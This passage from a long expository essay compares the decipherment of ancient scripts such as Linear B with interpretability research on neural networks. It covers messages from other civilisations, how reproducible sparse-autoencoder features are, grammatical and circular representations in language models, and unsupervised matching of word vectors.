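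Later work has begun to deal with the choice of language. *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (2020) adds a way to measure how close a lost language is to each of several known ones. The measure gave the right relatives for Gothic and Ugaritic. For Iberian, an ancient language of Spain, it gave no strong evidence of a link with Basque, which agrees with most specialists. A method that can return no match is closer to what Ventris needed in 1951, when he was still trying Etruscan. Tamburini's *On automatic decipherment of lost ancient scripts relying on combinatorial optimisation* (2025) improves the matching. The program searches directly for the best assignment of signs and lets one sign correspond to several, or to none. It outperformed earlier systems on the standard tests and on three new ones.

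### Messages from other minds

Astronomers who search for radio signals from other civilisations have taken an interest in decipherment. In "Beyond Linear B", an essay in the NASA volume, Richard Saint-Gelais concludes that the success with Linear B does not carry over to such signals, even though both its script and its language were unknown.

He argues that a reader has to supply a context for a sign rather than extract the meaning from it. When he draws two triangles pointing in opposite directions on the blackboard, his students are baffled until he tells them to imagine seeing the drawing in a lift, where it marks the button that opens the doors. Decipherers of human scripts have much of this context. They know that people made the marks, and they can tell a syllabary from an alphabet by counting signs because human scripts come in a few known types. Ventris could also recognise Greek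 once enough of it had appeared, which nobody could do with a language from another planet.

Saint-Gelais makes the decipherment sound more self-contained than it was. He describes a "purely formal method" that led from the grid to Greek, but leaves out the names of Cretan towns, which Ventris needed to assign sounds to the grid before he could recognise any Greek. Including them would strengthen his case, because he says earlier in the essay that proper names help decipherers and that we could not recognise them in an alien message.

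The argument against him is that science could play the same role as the place names. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that all technical civilisations must share mathematics and the laws of nature, which would serve as a cosmic Rosetta Stone. In 1960 Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, an artificial language that he thought any intelligent being could work out from logic alone. C. L. DeVito and R. T. Oehrle proposed starting with the chemical elements and the melting points of pure substances, agreeing on units of measurement, and then moving on to more interesting subjects. The astronomer Jean Heidmann thought we could simply transmit an encyclopaedia, because its pictures would explain its text.

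The Maya case suggests that moving from numbers to other subjects is the difficult step. Scholars understood Maya arithmetic long before they could read the inscriptions, and Finney and Bentley think this early success held them back. In Linear B, too, the numerals were the easiest part, but they revealed no sounds and little about most of the words. Denning makes a related objection to Heidmann. Repetition in a message helps a reader restore a damaged text or recognise a code, but the reader still has to understand the recovered text.

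Even a mathematical message relies on assumptions. Frank Drake proposed sending a picture as a string of dots whose number is the product of two primes, such as 17 × 23, so that the receiver would arrange them in a rectangle with those sides. Saint-Gelais thinks this is about as close to self-explanatory as a message can get, but the scheme works only if the receiver thinks of rectangles rather than triangles or hexagons. Whyte's *Mathematical SETIbacks* uses the history and philosophy of mathematics to raise a further problem for Drake's scheme.

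The optimists have a better argument, which is that someone sending a message to another planet would try to make it easy to read, whereas the palace clerks wrote for colleagues who already knew the language. Douglas Vakoch has proposed a sequence of pictures in which a human figure raises and lowers an arm, with separate areas for the noun, verb, adjective and adverb. A reader could guess what a symbol meant from one picture and check the guess against the next, much as scholars compared words with ideograms. Saint-Gelais agrees that such a sequence might work by trial and error, and suggests trying it first on people who haven't been told what it means. Success with them would be weak evidence that readers on another planet could understand it, because the people tested would share the designer's habits of drawing.

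Saint-Gelais finds some hope in clues that the writer never intended. Decipherers have worked out which way to read an inscription from the blank space at the end of its last line. He therefore recommends sending as many different messages as possible, so that a reader can test guesses from one against another. Ventris also benefited from unintended clues, such as the clerk's correction that linked signs 38 and 28.

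## Finding the units in a neural network

Bennett knew that the marks on the clay were signs, and he had to work out which shapes were variants of the same sign. In a neural network, it isn't clear what should count as a sign. An investigator has to find units in the network's lists of numbers before counting them or studying how they are related.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Researchers at first looked for units in the individual numbers inside a network. In some layers, each number is the output of one small component, called a neuron, and they hoped to work out what each neuron stood for. This failed because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

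The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. It holds that a network represents more features than it has numbers, because each feature is a direction rather than a single number. Two numbers, for example, can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, one giving the distance across and the other the distance up. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other on the sheet, but any number can partly overlap. Overlapping arrows are hard to tell apart when many features are present at once, but much easier when only a few are. Usually only a few are present, since a sentence about horses, for example, is rarely also about chemistry and tax law.

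Superposition is still a hypothesis. It accounts for the mixed responses of neurons, but the method most researchers use to list features assumes it without testing it.

### Sums of a few features

That method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here x is the representation, b is a constant vector, and each d is a feature, a vector of length 1. Each a is the strength of the corresponding feature in this input. It is never negative and is usually zero. The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of entries in x.

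One part of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the strengths from x. The decoder then adds up the features to give an approximation, x̂. Training adjusts both parts, over millions or billions of representations, to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A newer kind, called TopK, has no penalty, and its encoder keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

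Suppose that representations have only two numbers and the list has three features: "horse" at (1, 0), "plural" at (0, 1) and "bronze" at (0.6, 0.8). The representation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2 × bronze and 1.2 × horse + 1.6 × plural. The error is zero either way, but with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for bronze alone and 0.28 for horse and plural together, so training favours bronze. If the text was about several horses, that answer is wrong. The method works only if representations usually contain few features.

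The autoencoder also fails if two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, points out that no amount of data then shows that they are separate. The autoencoder also doesn't name the features it finds. A person or a language model has to look at the inputs on which a feature is strong and decide what they have in common.

### Two runs, two lists

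Bennett's list of signs was useful because other scholars could check it against the tablets and agree. Independent researchers should likewise arrive at the same list of features in a neural network. This is easy to test. An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, so a researcher can train it again from different ones and compare the lists.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same eight billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. An autoencoder's features come in no meaningful order, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of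 the angle between two features' vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder or decoder vectors, and both cosines were at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

By this test, 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with 131,000 features in each list. Even with nine runs on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in a list appeared in no other list.

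A cosine of 0.7 is a stricter standard than it sounds, because in hundreds of dimensions two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its behaviour well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other run responded to odd characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the other autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect that the legal feature existed.

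### Splitting and merging

The number of Linear B signs was evidence about the script. Researchers choose the length of a feature list before training, however, so it is not evidence about the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against confusing this length with the number of features the network has, which nobody knows.

Leask and colleagues asked whether lists of different lengths at least describe the same features. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from a longer list into a shorter one. If the approximation improved, the feature carried information that the shorter list lacked. If it got worse, the shorter list already covered that information, which was now counted twice. They found many features of both kinds. The list of 1,536 features had 657 with no close counterpart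 in the list of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Longer lists also split single features into several. In earlier work that Leask and colleagues cite, one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three in a longer list, including one for letters and one for digits.

They also found the reverse, in which several features merge. Three colours and three shapes can be represented by six features, and a blue square then uses two of them. A longer list can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square uses only one, as if Evans's printers had cut a separate character for every common pair of signs. The limit on active features favours the nine, although they add no information.

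To see how common merging was, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 features of one list, treating each feature as a representation. The new autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to represent each original. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. They also showed a language model the parts of a feature and asked which of five features they came from. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the original features, so much of the longer list was not made only of these simpler pieces.

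They conclude that no list length gives a complete set of indivisible units, and that researchers should choose the length that suits the task. They do not know whether a definitive set of units exists.

### Features in a network that has learnt nothing

Researchers had mostly judged feature lists by whether the features made sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested that standard on networks that could not have learnt anything. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and replaced those numbers with random ones of similar size. Then they trained autoencoders on the random networks exactly as they did on the real ones.

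A language model used examples to describe each of 100 features from each autoencoder. It then had to use each description to tell which words in new examples had been marked correctly. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a word.

Scores on this last control were close to chance, but in many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. A good description is therefore weak evidence that the network has learnt the feature, much as Gordon's translation of a tablet was no evidence that he could read it.

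The features of the random networks still had meaning. A random network gives the same word similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues could tell the two kinds of network apart by counting the words that set off each feature. In the random networks, features responded to one word or a few at every depth, while in the trained ones they responded to a wider range in the later layers. The researchers say the usual scores can't establish that autoencoders capture what trained networks have learnt, but that their result doesn't show that autoencoders miss it.

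Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the network, for example by keeping every feature close to its random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well their features could be described, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. When the features were used to edit what the network knew, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normally trained ones 0.72.

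They also tested the autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, made some common and others rare, and built each representation from about 20 of them. All four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43 per cent. Bennett also had trouble with rare items, since signs 18 and 19 appeared too seldom for him to classify, but he could see that they existed.

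### The case for agreement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that agreement between runs should be a standard test, and that good training can achieve it. They report an agreement score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a language model. This can't be compared directly with the 30 and 42 per cent above, because it is the average cosine of the paired features, whereas Paulo and Belrose gave the share of pairs that passed a threshold.

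Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. If no two combinations of *k* or fewer features produce the same representation, and the data are rich enough, only one list can reproduce the data exactly with *k* features at a time. The list of horse, plural and bronze meets the first condition if one feature may be active, but not if two may be. The data condition is harder to meet. The theorem uses *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* features from the list. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is a number of data points with more than 360 digits.

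So the theorem guarantees nothing about real networks, though its requirements may be stricter than necessary. In an artificial test with 16 features, three active at a time, the theorem would require 940,800 examples. TopK recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

The most thorough measurement comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared at least 95 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing at most 5 per cent of the time. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 per cent.

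Removing the stable features damaged the approximation and the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to capitals, punctuation and fragments of words. Together they occupied much the same region of the space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each run seems to have divided that shared region in its own way.

Agreement also distinguished a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, they found almost no stable features, although the automatic descriptions could still score highly.

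How far runs agree depends on the kind of autoencoder, as their results on GPT-2 show:

| Kind | How it limits active features | Active features | Variation reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | Several fixed limits at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | A minimum strength learnt for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
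| TopK | One fixed limit | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The kinds of sparse autoencoder whose features agree most across runs reproduce the network's representations least well. Agreement also falls when more features may be active. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64 per cent of features were stable across three runs with 64 active, 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. The representations in that model have only 512 numbers, so 256 is a large number of active features. Features that matched were active on the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90, so the matches are unlikely to be geometric coincidences.

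The amount of training data affects which features a sparse autoencoder finds more than how accurate its approximation is. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens the approximation was nearly as good, but only 2 per cent of the features matched. With 50 million, 29 per cent matched.

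The best method so far comes from Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*. An ordinary encoder calculates the strengths in one step. Choi and colleagues found that its estimates are often poor and distort the features during training, so they replaced it with a search for the best strengths for each input. This recovered the true features almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language networks, agreement between runs was 17.6 per cent higher for the features, and 35.9 per cent higher for their strengths, than the average of six existing methods.

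Two lists of features can agree completely and still be wrong. Two autoencoders that both tend to merge features could each list "blue square", just as two editors who relied on Evans's typeface would both have repeated its mistakes. In the artificial tests of Choi and colleagues, where the answer was known, the methods that gave the most consistent results from run to run were also the most accurate, with a correlation of 0.90 for the features. In real networks the answer isn't known, but an investigator can test what a feature does. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes removing each feature of a matched pair in turn and reporting for how many pairs the two removals change the network's output in the same way.

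## Looking for inflection and grids in a neural network

Kober could see only whether two words ended in the same sign or in different ones. A network represents words as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so an investigator can also subtract one word's vector from another's to get what researchers call an offset. If the offset from *dog* to *dogs* is nearly the same as the offset from *cat* to *cats*, and the same holds for other nouns, the network encodes the plural in a regular way. Words related by a constant offset are the closest counterpart in a network to Kober's triplets, whose members differed only in a recurring set of endings.

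### Stems and endings in numbers

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how to test for an offset:

| Noun | Singular | Plural | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | (4, 1) | (5, 3) | (1, 2) |
| *cat* | (2, 2) | (3.1, 3.9) | (1.1, 1.9) |

The average offset is (1.05, 1.95), which has a length of 2.21. To test it, we add it to the position of a noun that did not contribute to the average. If *horse* is at (5, 5), its plural should be at (6.05, 6.95). If the network has *horses* at (6, 7), the prediction misses by only 0.07, and the pattern holds for this noun.

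Now suppose that *horses* is at (4, 6). The prediction misses by 2.26, whereas predicting no change from *horse* would miss by only 1.41. One such noun could be an exception, but if most nouns gave errors of this size, the network would have no constant offset for the plural.

A grid needs several endings at once. In a network it would mean that each word's vector is roughly the sum of two parts:

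word ≈ stem part + ending part

Verbs provide a small example:

| | Plain form | With *-s* | With *-ed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *walk* | (4, 1) | (5, 3) | (3, 4) |
| *jump* | (2, 2) | (3, 4) | (1, 5) |
| *call* | (5, 5) | (6, 7) | ? |

Each *-s* form is its plain form plus (1, 2), and each *-ed* form is its plain form plus (−1, 3), so *called* should be at (4, 8). The three plain forms and the two offsets give all nine vectors. For a thousand verbs with the same three forms, 1,002 vectors would give all 3,000. A grid of signs reduces the work in a similar way, since Ventris needed only twenty sounds to fill 75 places.

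The division between stem and ending is partly arbitrary. If we add (1, 0) to every stem part and subtract it from every ending part, the sums stay the same, so only the differences between stems, and between endings, are well defined.

*Vector Space Morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021) uses this model for Korean verbs. Adding a single "past" vector to the present-tense forms of "go" and "pick" moves both from the present-tense region to the past-tense region. The researchers use this addition to construct the vectors, so we would have to measure a trained network to find out whether it arranges its own vectors this way.

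### Word analogies since 2013

Offsets became well known in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues published word2vec, a small network that learns one vector per word from the words that occur near it. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a result close to the vector for *queen*. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) describes this as a return of the parallelogram model of analogy, which had produced few successes after it was first proposed. The four words form a parallelogram if the offset from *man* to *king* equals the offset from *woman* to *queen*. According to *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015), people were impressed that nobody had trained the network to solve analogies.

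Theorists have since traced the parallelograms to the way words keep company. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) summarises several of their proofs, most of which use a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, w) = log [ P(x, w) / (P(x) P(w)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is high when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose *many* is eight times as common near *dogs* as near *dog*, and also eight times as common near *cats* as near *cat*. Each plural's PMI with *many* then exceeds its singular's by the same amount, log 8. If the ratios match in this way for every neighbouring word, the rows of PMI values for the four words form a parallelogram. A linear projection that compresses the rows into shorter vectors preserves the parallelogram, because equal differences remain equal. These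 matching differences between singular and plural therefore come from distributional evidence, which is also what Kober had.

The usual test of the method made it look better than it was. Given three words, such as *dog*, *dogs* and *horse*, the test calculates where the fourth should be and accepts the nearest word in the vocabulary as the answer, normally excluding the three given words. In the failed example above, the predicted point is 2.21 from *horse* and 2.26 from *horses*, so the nearest word is *horse*. With *horse* excluded, the answer becomes *horses* unless another word is closer, and the test counts it as correct even though the offset pointed the wrong way. *Take and Took* objects that the test looks only for the one best answer. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) explains that vector arithmetic can solve analogies even when the words don't form an exact parallelogram.

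Scores also depended on the choice of questions. In 2016 Anna Gladkova and her colleagues published a broader collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that one set of word vectors scored above 80 per cent on the earlier test but 28 per cent on this one.

Parallelograms may still describe the analogies that people find natural. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) adjusted an older set of word vectors to make the parallelograms more exact, using 123,454 analogies built from 4,422 word pairs. The adjusted vectors better predicted how both people and language models completed analogies, but this does not show how a language model represents the words internally.

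### Grammatical directions in a language model

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) avoided the nearest-word test in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They examined the vectors that LLaMA-2, a language model with seven billion adjustable numbers, uses to choose its next word. Each of the 32,000 tokens the model can produce has a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the model multiplies by its representation of the text so far to get a score for that token.

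They collected word pairs for 27 contrasts, including 63 nouns with their plurals, 47 verbs with their past forms, 11 male and female words, and 46 English words with French translations. For each contrast they left out one pair, averaged the offsets of the others, and measured how far the left-out pair's offset pointed in the average direction. They did the same with 100,000 random word pairs for comparison. In 26 of the 27 contrasts, the real pairs aligned with the average much better than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus* and *seats*.

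This is good evidence for grammatical directions, since a pair left out of the average still pointed in a similar direction. But a shared direction is a weaker result than a constant offset. Offsets of (1, 2) and (3, 6) point the same way, but the second is three times as long, so adding the first in its place would fall short of the right word. Some contrasts also rested on very few pairs, with only five for the prefix *un-* and four for pronouns and their possessives. Park and colleagues could use only words that the model treats as one token, which excluded *princess* because the model splits it into *prin* and *cess*.

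They then used the directions to change the model's output. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was *king*. As they added more of the male-to-female direction to the representation of the text, *queen* became the most likely word and *king* fell out of the top five. In some other sentences *queen* did not become the most likely word, but words such as *woman* and *her* became more likely.

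Park and colleagues also found that training leaves the vectors partly undetermined, because the model's predictions depend only on the products of word vectors and text vectors. If we transform all the word vectors with an invertible matrix A, and all the text vectors with the inverse of its transpose, every product stays the same, and so does every prediction. Equal offsets stay equal, because x − y = z − w implies Ax − Ay = Az − Aw, but angles can change. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but doubling the first entry of each gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. An investigator can therefore rely on equal offsets more safely than on angles, much as the evidence behind Ventris's grid fixed the relations between signs but not their sounds.

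Park and colleagues had to choose a measure of angle to compare directions. They assumed that contrasts which can vary independently, such as male or female and English or French, should be at right angles, and they derived a measure from the spread of all the word vectors. On Gemma-2B, another model, their measure matched the meanings of the contrasts, but the ordinary measure did not. A post on the forum LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, challenges their conclusions about right angles, but this does not affect the evidence that pairs share a direction.

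A word's representation may contain more than one kind of stem and ending. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied two kinds of attention head, the components that pass information from one position in a text to another. Some heads copy a word's meaning, and others copy its written form. When they transformed LLaMA-2's representations with the weights of the meaning heads, analogies such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing* came out right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent without the transformation. The heads that copy the written form allowed a different sort of arithmetic, such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*. The untransformed vector mixes the two kinds of information, which makes offsets of either kind harder to see.

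The result also depends on which layer is examined. A language model gives each token a starting vector before its first layer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares these vectors in six models with between 135 million and 671 billion adjustable numbers, and finds that they group a word's typographic variants but not its grammatical forms. The early layers of a small GPT-2 did not group the grammatical forms either, although larger models may differ. Since language models inflect words correctly, the regularity of inflection must arise in later layers or depend on the surrounding text.

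Two studies give reasons to doubt that offsets are constant or purely grammatical. Finnish nouns, like those in Linear B, fall into classes that form their cases differently. In *Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models* (2025), a simple classifier identified a noun's class from its offsets 53 per cent of the time. If every noun had the same offset for a given case, the offset would carry no information about class. A Finnish grid would therefore be only approximate, although the word vectors carried much clearer information about case and number than about class.

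The other study, *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025), examines networks trained on speech. English noun plurals and third-person verbs usually end in the same sound, as in *dogs* and *runs*, so an offset learnt from plurals might represent the sound and not the grammar. The paper tests whether offsets carry over between nouns and verbs, and concludes that grammatical form plays only "a highly restricted role". Treating such an offset as grammatical would resemble Kober's mistake about the town names, because a regular change of ending does not reveal which category it marks.

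### One plural for many languages

If a network encoded the plural separately for each language, an investigator would have to find each encoding separately. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that a model uses for many languages. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90 per cent English, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages.

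Brinkmann and colleagues took their sentences from a collection in which linguists had marked the grammar of every word. For each language and each grammatical category, such as number or tense, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the category from the model's representations. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and estimated how strongly each of the autoencoder's features influenced each probe. They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared these lists between languages.

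For some categories, up to half of the features that appeared on either list appeared on both. Two lists of 32 overlap that much when they share about 21 features, which would be very unlikely if the lists were unrelated. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

To test how much the probes depended on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. For Llama, the probes' accuracy fell to 61 per cent, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent.

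Some features were shared between categories. On average, two categories shared 13.9 per cent of their multilingual features, but singular and masculine shared 40.6 per cent. Many languages express both with one ending, so an investigator looking for a separate column for each would find them partly merged.

Brinkmann and colleagues also altered a single feature while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely affected the other categories. They had to choose the strength of the feature by trial and error, often going beyond the range seen in normal use, and some translations turned into nonsense. Features with a strong effect on a probe sometimes had much less effect on the model's output.

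### Days that form a circle

Some regular patterns cannot be constant offsets. Suppose that moving from any day to the next always added the same vector, *o*. Seven steps from Monday would give Monday + 7*o*, but seven days after Monday is Monday again, so *o* must be zero and every day would have the same vector.

Placing the seven days evenly around a circle solves the problem. The rule is still regular, but each step to the next day is a rotation of about 51 degrees. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for the days of the week and the months of the year, both in calendar order.

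Engels and colleagues tested whether the models use the circles by asking questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered only 8, even though it has the circle. For the two models that could do the task, the researchers moved the day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the representation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole representation with one from a question about another day.

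They also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B but interpret it differently. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

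Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved its representation of the day halfway to a neighbouring day along the circle. This changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance off the circle, in the direction that separates early from late, changed the prediction by one to two hours. They conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful in between. Days are already discrete, so this result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour.

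Their experiment with ordinary text also tests for a grid. They took 49,678 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and replaced that name with each of the other six, which gives a grid with excerpts as rows and days as columns. Vectors for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not far short of the 0.90 between neighbouring days. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted each excerpt's own average, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the vectors formed seven clear clusters, so the preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together. A sum of a context part and a day part therefore describes these vectors fairly well, but the grid doesn't show that its columns form a circle.

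### Searching without labels

Most of this work starts with words whose meaning and grammar the researcher already knows, which Kober did not have. Park and colleagues used lists of nouns and plurals drawn up by people who know English. Brinkmann and colleagues used an autoencoder that found its features without labels, but they chose which features to study using sentences with the grammar already marked. Such experiments can show that a network encodes a distinction the researcher already had in mind, but they cannot reveal a regularity that nobody thought to look for.

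Working from pairs also limits which concepts a researcher can study. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that defining a direction by contrasting pairs does not extend naturally to a feature with no opposite, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the mathematics to concepts of this sort, such as whether a word names an animal.

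Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran a search much closer to Kober's. They calculated the offsets between all pairs of features in autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b, then clustered the offsets without using any information about what the features meant. If the model used one vector for "capital of" and another for "female", each should have produced a cluster, but they found mostly noise.

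To see why, Li and colleagues examined word pairs whose relations they already knew, such as *Austria* and *Vienna* or *Switzerland* and *Bern*. In the earliest layer, the direction in which the vectors varied most corresponded to word length. *Switzerland* is much longer than the other three words, which distorted the parallelogram that the four words should have formed. They removed such distractions by finding directions in which groups differ greatly from each other but vary little within themselves, and the clusters and parallelograms became much clearer. This improvement depended on labels, because the method requires the groups in advance.

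An investigator could remove the effect of word length without knowing what any word meant, much as Bennett learnt to ignore a clerk's extra strokes. But Li and colleagues could not always identify the other distractions. The number of comparisons was another obstacle, because 16,000 features form about 128 million pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A search of a network might do better with restrictions like Kober's, such as comparing only words that occur in similar contexts.

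Engels and colleagues had more success by looking for a different kind of structure. An autoencoder tends to use one feature at a time, so it often covers a circle with many features that point in different directions within one plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that autoencoders break up curved shapes like this, which hides the shapes when features are examined one at a time. To find such shapes, Engels and colleagues grouped GPT-2's features by similarity into 1,000 clusters and plotted the part of the representations that each cluster accounted for. In three of the plots, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle.

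Engels and colleagues made the clusters without labels, but they recognised the circles by eye, while looking at the English word for each point. They also devised a score for how hard a cluster is to divide into simpler features. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th out of 1,000, so someone checking the clusters in order of score would have reached all three within the first 28. Engels and colleagues do not know whether they failed to interpret the other high-scoring clusters or whether few interpretable ones exist.

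In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the shortest closed path through the seven average vectors visits the days in calendar order, so someone who could not read the words could still work out their sequence from the distances alone. An investigator who knew about the seven-day week might also guess from the cycle of seven that the points were days. Seven unlabelled points can be matched to the seven days in 5,040 ways, but knowing their order around the circle leaves only 14, because any point could be Monday and the week could run in either direction.

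## Matching a neural network to a known language without paired examples

The circle of days can be labelled in several ways because it is so regular. An irregular shape may fit a labelled copy in only one way, in which case the shape alone is enough to label its points. An investigator could therefore try to read a network's vectors by rotating a second set of vectors, whose meanings are known, until the two sets line up.

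### Turning one set of words onto another

Suppose we have vectors for three English words, and for three words A, B and C in a language we can't read:

| English word | Vector | Unknown word | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *horse* | (4, 0) | A | (−1, −2) |
| *foal* | (3, 2) | B | (0, 4) |
| *wheel* | (−2, 1) | C | (−2, 3) |

The distances within each set can be compared with those in the other, but the coordinates can't, because each set has its own axes. *Horse* and *foal* are 2.2 apart, *foal* and *wheel* 5.1, and *horse* and *wheel* 6.1. B and C are 2.2 apart, A and C 5.1, and A and B 6.1. So A must be *wheel*, B *horse* and C *foal*, and a quarter turn anticlockwise moves each English word onto its match.

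We need to test the match on a word we didn't use to find it. If *cart* is at (−3, −1), the same turn takes it to (1, −3), and the unknown word at that point should mean "cart".

Ventris's grid could not label itself like this, because its rows are interchangeable. Words are spread much less evenly.

Real vocabularies have many thousands of words, and the distances between words in one vocabulary only roughly match those in another. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes several ways to match them. One compares the distributions of each word's similarities to the rest of its own vocabulary, and another looks for the way to move one set of points onto the other with the least total movement.

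*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) matched word vectors from two languages by training two programs against each other. The vectors, of 300 numbers each, had already been made from each language's Wikipedia, and the paper used those for the 200,000 most common words in each language. One program learnt to distinguish vectors of the first language from those of the second. The other adjusted a matrix W, which multiplies every vector of the first language, until the first program could no longer tell them apart. Conneau and colleagues kept W close to a rotation (or a mirror image), so that the distances within the first language stayed the same.

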